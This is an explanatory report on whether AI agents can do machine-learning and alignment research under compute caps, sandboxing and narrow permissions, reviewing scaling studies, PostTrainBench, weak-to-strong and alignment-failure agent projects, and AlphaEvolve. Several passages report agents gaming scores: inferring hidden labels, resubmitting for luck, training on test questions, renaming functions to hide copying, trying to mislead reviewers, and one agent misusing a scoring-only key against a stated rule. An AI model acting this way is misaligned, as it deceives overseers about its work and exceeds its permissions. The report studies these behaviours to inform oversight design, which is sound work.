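Small models are very sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. When Lourie and colleagues sampled settings at random, 7.9% came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A careless small experiment may therefore compare one badly tuned model with another.

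The number of settings tried at each size also mattered. With 4 there was no visible scaling law, with 16 it was still unreliable, and only with 256 was it accurate. The optimiser agent tried four learning rates. It presumably started from sensible values for everything else, which is probably better than making four random draws, but some of its 9% could still be due to tuning.

Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on an old question, whether a transformer works better with its normalisation layers (which keep the numbers inside the network in a manageable range) before or after each main step. The field took nearly three years to settle on "before". Their experiment used models of up to 134 million parameters and about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. The results also favoured "before", mostly because the "after" design was harder to tune at every size. But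 in the long-range forecast, "before" stayed ahead only if the two designs shared a floor. If each had its own, "after" appeared to win eventually. The researchers also knew the accepted answer when they weighed this evidence, whereas an agent testing a new idea would not.

Poor tuning can also exaggerate the benefit of a new optimiser. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with ten others on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Adjusting AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training up to twice as fast, so many claims that a new optimiser doubled training speed came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. The best alternatives were still 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. If that trend continued, they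 would offer no speedup at the scale of a company's main model.

Qiu and colleagues disagree. They used rules to adjust the learning rate and another setting, weight decay, for each model's size. Three of the alternative optimisers then kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the speedup quickly vanished when the rules were wrong. So a shrinking lead may be due to the optimiser itself or to poor tuning of the larger models. Neither group tested models above 1.4 billion parameters, so we can't infer much from either result about the company's full training run.

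### Some gains grow with scale

The opposite error is to abandon an idea because it does little on a small model. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied Canon layers, which add direct connections between neighbouring tokens and take little compute. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of text, their benefit was mostly too small to distinguish from noise. He then analysed 64 runs with up to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. In every setting, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them. At 8 billion parameters, models with Canon layers needed about 30% less training text to reach the same score on a standard knowledge test.

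Each of the largest runs cost roughly $100,000 and took about 40,000 accelerator-hours, nearly four times what the 64-accelerator cap would allow. But Allen-Zhu had already seen the benefit in models with under 100 million parameters, trained on artificial data designed to isolate particular skills. A better test can therefore make up for some missing compute. Allen-Zhu helped develop both the layers and the artificial tests, so it would be useful to see other groups get the same result with their own ideas.

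According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To study how such gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from a small transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Comparisons at several sizes suggested that the gains from most of these changes varied little with scale.

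The main exception was the transformer, which the group compared with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023, the group attributed 88% of the progress they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla correction. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their evidence that small experiments understate some gains also depends on extrapolating far beyond small experiments.

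If they are right, a capped agent could reliably find many modest improvements but would tend to underrate the rare ones that matter most. It might still find them. The transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at the smallest sizes, so a small test would have shown which was better but understated how much better it would be at larger sizes.

### Which research loses most under a compute cap

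*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for each innovation's original paper. About half could have been developed on 8 or fewer Nvidia H100 accelerators, and about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, so the agent's week on 64 accelerators would be enough to run them nearly 400 times.

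These figures probably understate how restrictive caps are. Barnett counted only reported experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work showing that an idea still held at scale. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, total compute also grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 operations in 2028, about 65 times the agent's weekly allowance. However, researchers under a cap would probably use their compute more carefully than the researchers behind these papers had to.

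A cap also affects some kinds of research more than others. The table lists them in rough order, from least to most affected.

| Kind of research | What a capped agent can do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels and other exact speedups | Check that the output is unchanged and time the code | Tests of code that coordinates many machines |
| Interpretability | Study small models, or large ones if it may read their weights | Little to the cap itself, but a lot if it cannot read large models |
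| Data selection | Reject clearly worse datasets | Close calls, and choices whose ranking changes with size |
| Architecture and optimisers | Find gains that are similar at every scale | Gains that grow, and warning that others shrink |
| Reinforcement learning | Screen out methods that fail early | The ceiling that each method eventually reaches |
| Failures of large runs | Study known causes in miniature | Most failures that nobody has seen before |

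#### Kernels and exact speedups

A kernel is a small program that carries out a calculation on an accelerator. If a new kernel gives the same output as the old one in less time, nobody has to train a large model to prove that it works. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations needed negligible computation for reasons like this. Some of them still needed a lot of hardware at once. ZeRO, a method for splitting a model's training across accelerators, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s for its tests, so a cap of 8 accelerators would have prevented those tests, however long the accelerators ran. For this kind of work, a company could lend an agent many accelerators for a few minutes and still keep the total computation small.

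#### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a trained model works internally. Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, so an agent doing this research is limited mostly by whether it has permission to read the weights. Without that permission, it can study a small model instead, but the large one may not work the same way.

There is little direct evidence on how often that hope is justified. The closest is *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which studied behaviour rather than internal workings. It tested models with 25 million and 1 billion parameters on the same invented worlds to see whether they had learned the direction of cause and effect. One mix of training data led to more reversed answers than another at both sizes. But the large model reversed only 6 of the 17 worlds that the small one reversed, about as many as expected by chance. This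 is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to explain a particular behaviour of a large model by finding it in a small one.

#### Data selection

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points each. They tested how often results from small models correctly predict which of two datasets is better for the billion-parameter model. Ranking the datasets by their results at 150 million parameters was right for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. None of eight ways of fitting a scaling law across several sizes did better for the same compute.

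That last result weakens the case for using a ladder of runs to reveal reversals. A ladder can predict that one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size never can, but in these experiments that advantage apparently didn't make up for the ladder's extra noise. The choice of measurement mattered more. Small models rarely got anything right on coding tests, so their accuracy was almost no help in comparing the datasets. When the researchers instead measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, they could predict the better dataset about 80% of the time.

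How well small experiments predict large ones also depends on training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 runs, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings of datasets was below 0.75 with standard learning rates. It rose above 0.92 when the small models were trained with much lower learning rates. A capped agent could make this change without using more compute.

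Some choices about data reverse with a small change in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times to repeat a limited dataset. With 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but with 80 million, 24 was clearly better. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have revealed this, because the reversal appears only when models of different sizes are compared. The 64-accelerator cap would easily allow both sizes. But the largest models in *DataDecide* used only about a twentieth of that cap, so the 80% figure may not hold across the further factor of 32,000.

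#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 accelerator-hours on how different methods improve with compute. They describe the success rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

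R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A method can improve quickly and still have a low ceiling. For example, suppose two methods start from zero with B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 61% and takes 3,000 hours. After 1,000 hours, the first leads by 25% to about 15%. They are equal after about 8,100 hours, and after 100,000 hours the second leads by 59% to just under 50%.

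Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that looked better at small budgets ended up worse at large ones. They could often detect this early. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run closely predicted its result at 100,000. That extrapolates by only a factor of two, however, and they usually excluded about the first 1,500 hours because fits that included them were less stable. The optimiser agent's original 600 hours would have ended before the useful data began. Some methods became unstable only beyond 3,500 to 4,000 hours, which the 64-accelerator week could reach if its chips were comparable.

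#### Failures of large runs

Large training runs sometimes suffer loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss that may need someone to step in. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 of them. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the data that had set off the spike. The length of a run matters as well as the size of the model. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, 52% of the spikes in a 32-billion-parameter run came in the first 40% of training, so an agent that watched a shortened run could have missed nearly half of them.

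Researchers can provoke some of these failures on purpose. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) did so in models with 162 million to 1.4 billion parameters by choosing the learning rate carefully. In those experiments, skipping the few tokens with extreme losses removed the spikes but left the model worse overall. An agent could do this sort of work under a cap, and researchers would not need to try a remedy on a large model if it had already failed on a small one.

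A model can also be too small to show a failure that occurs in larger ones. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that spikes seen in a chemistry model did not appear in versions with fewer than 10 layers. When a small model does spike, the cause may differ from the one in the large run. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have reproduced two kinds of instability at small scale, but lists the cause of spikes in large runs as an open problem.

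## What have AI agents achieved with capped compute in isolated environments?

The most direct evidence comes from four projects that gave agents real machine-learning research to do on small, fixed budgets. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents at Anthropic to find better ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct faults such as deception by training the models that had them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which has an agent improve a small training program overnight. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant.

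| Project | Agent | Model it trained | Limits | What it could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 billion parameters | Five days, 800 agent-hours in total | Data and training method, but not the scoring |
| Alignment failures | Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 for each fault | 2 to 7 billion parameters | 48 hours, with about 30 minutes on one accelerator per method | Data and training program, after an automated check |
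| Autoresearch | One coding agent | A small language model | 5 minutes on one accelerator per experiment | One training file |
| PostTrainBench | One agent at a time, from various companies | 1.7 to 4 billion parameters | 10 hours on one accelerator | Data and training method, but not the test or the starting model |

These projects provide better evidence about compute caps than about isolation. The PostTrainBench agents could use the open internet, and the agents working on alignment failures searched the web before each proposal. Both Anthropic projects also mainly used openly available models, so an agent had few company secrets to leak.

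### Training a strong model from a weak one's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters labels training examples for one with 4 billion. Some of the labels are wrong, and the aim is for the larger model to outperform the smaller one anyway. In the main task, the models judged which of two chat replies people prefer.

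The score is the "performance gap recovered", of which two human researchers managed 23% and the agents 97%:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling, the larger model trained on correct labels, is right 80% of the time. The researchers' student, with a score of 0.23, would then be right 64.6% of the time, and the agents' student, with 0.97, would be right 79.4% of the time.

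Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but it could read the others' findings on a shared forum and copy their code. The researchers removed all the correct labels from the sandboxes. An agent could get a score as often as it liked by sending its predictions to a server outside the sandbox.

The comparison with people somewhat favours the agents. The two researchers only tuned four methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also score as many attempts as they liked and keep whatever happened to do well on the test, so part of the 0.97 may be luck. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports a fairer check on maths and coding tasks that the agents had not optimised for. Their best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and even the coding score was twice the human result. Their second-best method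 scored 0.75 on maths but made the coding model worse.

The agents also gamed the scoring. In maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Another worked out some of the hidden labels from the way its score changed between submissions. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the cap was around ten across hundreds of hours, which would have made normal research very slow.

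The amount of direction agents received also affected their results. They did best when each started with a different but vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score instead of four times. In less formal trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, because they could no longer run a small test before committing to a full experiment.

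### The test at production scale

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The held-out score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong by combining it with the strong model's own preference. Suppose the weak model prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, Bayes' rule leaves A with a 21% chance, so the method corrects the label. If the strong model gives B only 55%, A still has a 66% chance, so the method keeps the label. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels much.

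The researchers suspect that they measured those preferences badly. They asked the model for a one-letter answer and did not try letting it reason first. Anthropic describes the method tested in production as the agents' most effective, but it had scored only 0.78 on the small models, well below the best method's 0.97. Because the production test covered only one idea and one simple way of measuring preferences, it is weak evidence that the agents' results fail to transfer.

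The test also moved the method to a larger model with different data at the same time as people, not the agents, adapted it. In the sandbox, an agent could have noticed that the preferences were weak, measured them another way and rerun the experiment. The method may not work at that scale, or it may have needed more of the trial and error that the agents had been doing.

Working on small models also limited which ideas the agents could find. Approaches that used reinforcement learning, or that taught the model through examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the models were too weak. Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on more capable models, but an agent that can test only small ones would have good reason to drop them.

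### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues chose ten well-known faults, including deception, compliance with harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents shared a forum and a survey of earlier research. An agent proposed a method, described it in a short paper and submitted the training code. Other models checked that the code matched the paper and used neither test data nor a stronger model's output. The code then trained a small open model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result.

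For each fault, the score combines three to five benchmarks. The program measures how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark, then takes the geometric mean. A method that closes the whole gap on two benchmarks and a tenth of it on a third scores 46%, while an ordinary average would give 70%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

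Anthropic posted an earlier version of the paper under the bolder title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. In that version, the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Chen and colleagues later dropped "Reliably" from the title, restricted the claim to "well-characterized" failures and wrote that the methods "largely" preserved general abilities.

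For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented their 30 proposals and scored them in the same way. On all seven faults that people worked on, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

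Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and could learn from every score. Choosing the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the result. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer would still look about 5 points better than it was. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal scored above zero after the check on general abilities, so the agents only had to beat zero there.

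The paper also warns that researchers at leading companies might have had more time and resources to develop better ideas. It presents the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

The methods transferred fairly well, though only to slightly larger models, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The gains persisted on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and mostly persisted in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised, so part of the success came from the researchers' choice of several varied benchmarks.

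In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in a near-production model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It could change only the training data, and it tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent had optimised for that same audit, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through later training on other tasks.

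This result is more encouraging than that of the Sonnet 4 test, perhaps because the agent could keep adjusting its solution on the target model. Its authority was still narrow because it could only supply data. But the company had to run that data through an unreleased model, which requires more trust than experiments on a small public one.

Across the main experiments, the team flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by luck. Others imitated the benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

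### Autoresearch and the five-minute experiment

Autoresearch restricts an agent much more. In the loop described in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* (2026), the agent edits a single file, which contains the model, the optimiser and the rest of the training program, and trains for five minutes on one accelerator. If the model predicts held-out text better than before, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else.

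The agent's loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight, according to the website Garry's List. In one series of 83 experiments, which would take about seven hours, the agent kept 15 changes. Some of these may have been luck, since the loop judges each change on one short run. The loop also has no human baseline, so the count does not show whether a person would have found better changes.

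The five-minute limit also favours changes that help short runs. One change halved the amount of text the model processes before each update, so more updates fitted into the five minutes. In a run lasting several weeks, which has plenty of updates anyway, the same change might do nothing or even waste compute.

According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy imagines a swarm of agents that tune small models together and promote the most promising ideas to larger and larger scales. An agent with a strict compute cap could help tune the small models, but someone else would have to run the larger tests.

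A team from SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on clusters, gave autoresearch more hardware. techntrek (2026) reports that one of the biggest gains came from raising a single optimiser setting from 0.95 to 0.98. Tuning like this can be worthwhile, but autoresearch could also do it on a single accelerator.

### Ten hours on one accelerator

PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model and one test on which to improve the model's score. A base model has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions well. The agent gets no starter code or training data. There are four base models and seven tests, making 28 combinations, and the tests cover subjects such as maths, coding and health advice. As a human baseline, PostTrainBench uses the official versions of the same models, which their developers post-trained for general use.

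*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer scores than the original paper. The two sets may not be exactly comparable, but the difference seems small, since GPT-5.4 scores 20.2 in the original paper and 19.0 in the newer table.

| Agent or model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
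| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer system | 39.0 |
| Official post-trained models | 51.1 |

The early gains are less impressive than they look, because base models often fail by putting the answer in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt raise their average score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions. Getting close to the official models would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning.

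The average also hides large differences between tests. With its weights, closing the full gap on any one test adds about 6.2 points. Opus 4.6 closed most of the gap in function calling, where a model must write a correct request to a piece of software. That accounts for about 5.5 of the 15.7 points it gained over the untrained models.

Agents beat the official models most clearly on function calling. One agent trained a Google model with 4 billion parameters to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But the agent optimised only for that test, while Google was building a general assistant. PostTrainBench does not test whether the agents' methods work on larger models or whether their specialised models are still good at anything else.

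The ten-hour limit hardly mattered for some agents. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped well before the tenth hour.

Agents scored higher when their work was better organised. The TrainExplorer system runs several agents, which choose strategies from a library of more than 300 papers and change one part of the training at a time. It scored 39.0 using GLM-5.2, while an ordinary coding agent using the same model scored 31.7. In a separate test on one base model, removing the library-based planning lowered the score from 37.8 to 32.5. Access to the right information can therefore substantially improve results even when the compute stays the same.

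Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, also improved a 35-billion-parameter open model by training it on records of successful post-training runs. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above their result for GPT-5.5. The agents did not have to find all their data themselves, because the researchers had downloaded datasets that earlier agents used on the same benchmark.

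In the original tests, a model that checked for cheating flagged Opus 4.6, the top scorer, 12 times in 84 runs. Some agents trained on the test questions, and Opus 4.6 once renamed functions, which hid the copying. Flagged runs received the base model's score.

In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had a key that it was supposed to use only for scoring. It acknowledged this rule after about two and a half hours, then broke it around hour seven, when its training was going badly. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context. A key that worked only for scoring requests would have prevented this.

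### Why sandbox scores can be too high or too low

Researchers tend to pick tasks that suit a sandbox, with small models, quick experiments and a single number to improve. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem that was "unusually well-suited to automation". If a fifth of a company's equally valuable projects suit a sandbox, and a restricted agent captures 90% of the value there but only 20% elsewhere, it captures 34% overall, while a benchmark made up of only the suitable projects would show 90%.

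The scores also don't measure much of the human work. Someone has to find a problem worth solving, turn it into a test, remove the shortcuts and check the results. The time people spend preparing an agent's environment offsets the time it saves on experiments. Wen and colleagues think that as agents take over proposing and running experiments, designing good tests becomes the main bottleneck in alignment research.

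Some important research may never be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, where both people and agents can miss systematic errors. An agent's work on such a task could look convincing and still be wrong. Good results on tasks with reliable scores offer little reassurance, because a separate program catches many of the mistakes in those tasks.

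A score can also understate what current agents can do, mainly because agents improve faster than researchers publish. Under the same ten-hour limit, scores rose from 9.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The weak-to-strong agents ran on Opus 4.6, so a repeat with a newer model might well get better results. It might also produce subtler cheating, which would make the score harder to interpret.

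The budgets are modest too. Ten hours on one accelerator costs around $30, and a cautious company could easily allow a hundred times as much. How much the extra compute would help depends on the agent, as the time-limit tests showed. In a study with a weak agent, a compute cap might not reduce performance, but that result could be out of date as soon as a better agent could use the extra compute.

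### The missing comparison

None of these projects tested the same agent with full and with restricted access. Chen and colleagues came closest by removing parts of their set-up one at a time and rerunning the agents on sycophancy. The score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the shared forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature review. Removing internet access made no detectable difference.

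These results are consistent with TrainExplorer's gain from its library, but they are weak evidence. Each condition had only one run. The two starting scores differ by about six points, as much as the forum seemed to add, possibly because of noise or differences in the set-up. The agents without internet access presumably still had the literature survey, so the test shows little about an agent with no outside information. No condition gave the agents a company's internal records, live training runs or a larger share of a cluster.

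A proper comparison would give copies of an agent the same real company project, model, instructions and deadline. Some copies would work in a sandbox with a compute cap, while others could also use the wider cluster and read past results and internal code. The company would test their final proposals on a large model, since scores on small models could miss the main benefit of wider access.

It would also help to vary compute and information separately, using four groups: one with little of either, one with more compute, one with more information, and one with more of both. If the group with more information did nearly as well as the group with more of both, the company could keep a tight compute cap and let agents read more. If only the group with more of both did well, relaxing one restriction at a time would achieve little.

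The number of runs needed to compare two conditions is a practical obstacle. Suppose one agent's repeated PostTrainBench scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, which is within the range that Rank and colleagues observed. Each condition would then need about 16 full sets of runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. A set costs up to $1,600 for Opus 4.6, including accelerators and model calls, so the comparison would cost up to about $50,000. An AI company could afford that, but a public benchmark has no internal records or shared cluster to give the agents, and repeating a real project 16 times would cost far more.

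Outside researchers could still test loosening some of the restrictions, for example by giving agents a larger compute budget or a richer library of past experiments. Only a company could test giving agents access to its own code and cluster, and that access would bring back the risks the restrictions are meant to prevent. The company could reduce those risks by giving the agents a copy of its systems, but a copy would lack the other users and changing workloads that make a live cluster difficult to work on.

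## Can research be split into narrow tasks with permissions to match?

The projects that tested agents under compute caps all used problems that people had already separated from a larger piece of research. A company that wants narrow permissions for all its agents would have to split up most of its research this way, including the parts that don't divide easily.

### What makes a task separable

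A research task is separable if a person can hand it over, do something else, and later use the result without redoing the work. This usually requires stated inputs, a bounded change, a test that is easy to run, and a person who integrates the result into the rest of the project. Each of these also helps the company set the agent's permissions, as the table shows for an agent assigned to speed up a kernel.

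| What the task needs | In this example | Permission that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Stated inputs | The current kernel and some sample data | Read those files |
| A bounded change | A new version of the kernel | Write one file |
| A cheap test | Check that the output is unchanged and time the code | Run the test program, but not edit it |
| A person who joins the result to the rest | An engineer merges the kernel into the training code | None, since the engineer does the merging |

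Now suppose the task is to find out why the company's latest model got worse at reading long documents. The cause might be in the data, the training code, the hardware or the evaluation, so nobody can list in advance what the agent will need to inspect or change. A person could split the investigation into narrower tasks, such as checking whether the evaluation changed between models, but choosing which checks to run is much of the work.

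Smaller tasks allow tighter permissions but make more work for people. Suppose a project would take a researcher 40 hours, and that describing each task, checking the result and combining it with the rest takes her an hour, however small the task is. Splitting the project into 10 tasks leaves her with 10 hours of work, but splitting it into 40 leaves her with 40 hours, as much as doing the whole project herself.

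### AlphaEvolve and tasks with an automatic score

The best results from narrow tasks come from Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), which introduced an agent of the same name that improves algorithms. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a written explanation of the goal, an initial program that solves the problem badly, and an evaluation function that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function. The user also marks which part of the program it may edit. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics paper that used the system, calls this part the "evolve block" and notes that nothing else changes from one round to the next.

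AlphaEvolve then repeats the same few steps, often thousands of times:

1. It picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
2. Google's Gemini models propose new versions. A fast model supplies a wide range of ideas, and a more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.
3. The evaluation function runs each new program and scores it.
4. The best programs go into the database, ready for the next round.

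*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that when the system chooses which programs to keep, it considers their scores but also tries to maintain variety, for example in length and complexity. Otherwise the search could fill up with near-copies of one early success.

This design makes permissions and compute caps easy to set. The agent only needs to read a few programs and suggest edits to one block, however long the search lasts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) points out that each evaluation has a fixed time limit, so total processor time grows in proportion to the number of model calls. If the limit were 10 minutes, 5,000 evaluations on one processor would take at most about 833 hours.

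Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The rule had been in production for over a year when the company announced it. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23%. This cut the total training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it originally. For another kernel, FlashAttention, the speedup was as much as 32.5%.

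On a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, a 1% saving would be more than 300 times the compute the capped agent uses in a week on 64 accelerators. So a narrow task can be very valuable if its result is used in a large system. The agent doesn't need access to that system to produce the result.

AlphaEvolve also suggested removing some unnecessary bits from a circuit in Google's AI chips. The circuit was already highly optimised, and a mistake in a chip is hard to correct after manufacture. Google could use the suggestion because it had strong methods to verify that the new circuit still did the same calculation.

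A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the next generation of those chips. In two days, the agent found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. Selected Google Cloud customers were offered AlphaEvolve in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), and it became generally available in July 2026.

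All these figures come from Google. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to about 20% of more than 50 open problems. The company gives no comparable figure for its infrastructure work, so outsiders can't tell how many searches produced nothing useful.

#### The work around the search

People do a lot of work before and after an automated search. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve for safety research, to search for better designs for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The team designed an environment, ran a small search and checked the results on measures that AlphaEvolve had not optimised. They then worked out why those results lagged behind the optimised ones, ran a larger search and dealt with new computing bottlenecks. They consider such tools promising for safety problems that people can frame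 as optimising one or more numbers.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that users often first state a problem in a form that doesn't suit AlphaEvolve's way of searching. A candidate program can also raise its score without solving the problem, for instance by returning a type of data that the evaluation function doesn't handle correctly. The user then has to notice the flaw, fix the function and start again.

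### Two research questions with no automatic score

Much research has no number to optimise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public at the time, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a tabular model, which makes predictions from tables, has changed in character.

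For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and further credit for accelerators. It also had full control of a virtual machine and could use the open web, so narrow permissions can't explain what went wrong. Researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

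Yet the agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed accelerator machines that kept crashing, and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to do things like deal with a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

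The agents did worst at deciding what to do next. They started with ideas similar to those of the human authors but rejected them after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The tabular agent tried six statistics, found that none worked, and concluded that the model's internal activity held no useful signal, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

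Feedback didn't help much. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better data or a different approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

Someone could have turned almost any of these experiments into a narrow task. For example, "Measure how well this statistic detects changes in these 20 datasets" has stated inputs, requires only a small program and gives a result that is easy to check. But a person would have had to choose datasets that would convince other researchers, and decide whether six failures were enough to give up. With this split, agents would do the work they did well and people would make the decisions the agents got wrong. People would still have a lot to do, since the original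 authors had spent months thinking about their questions.

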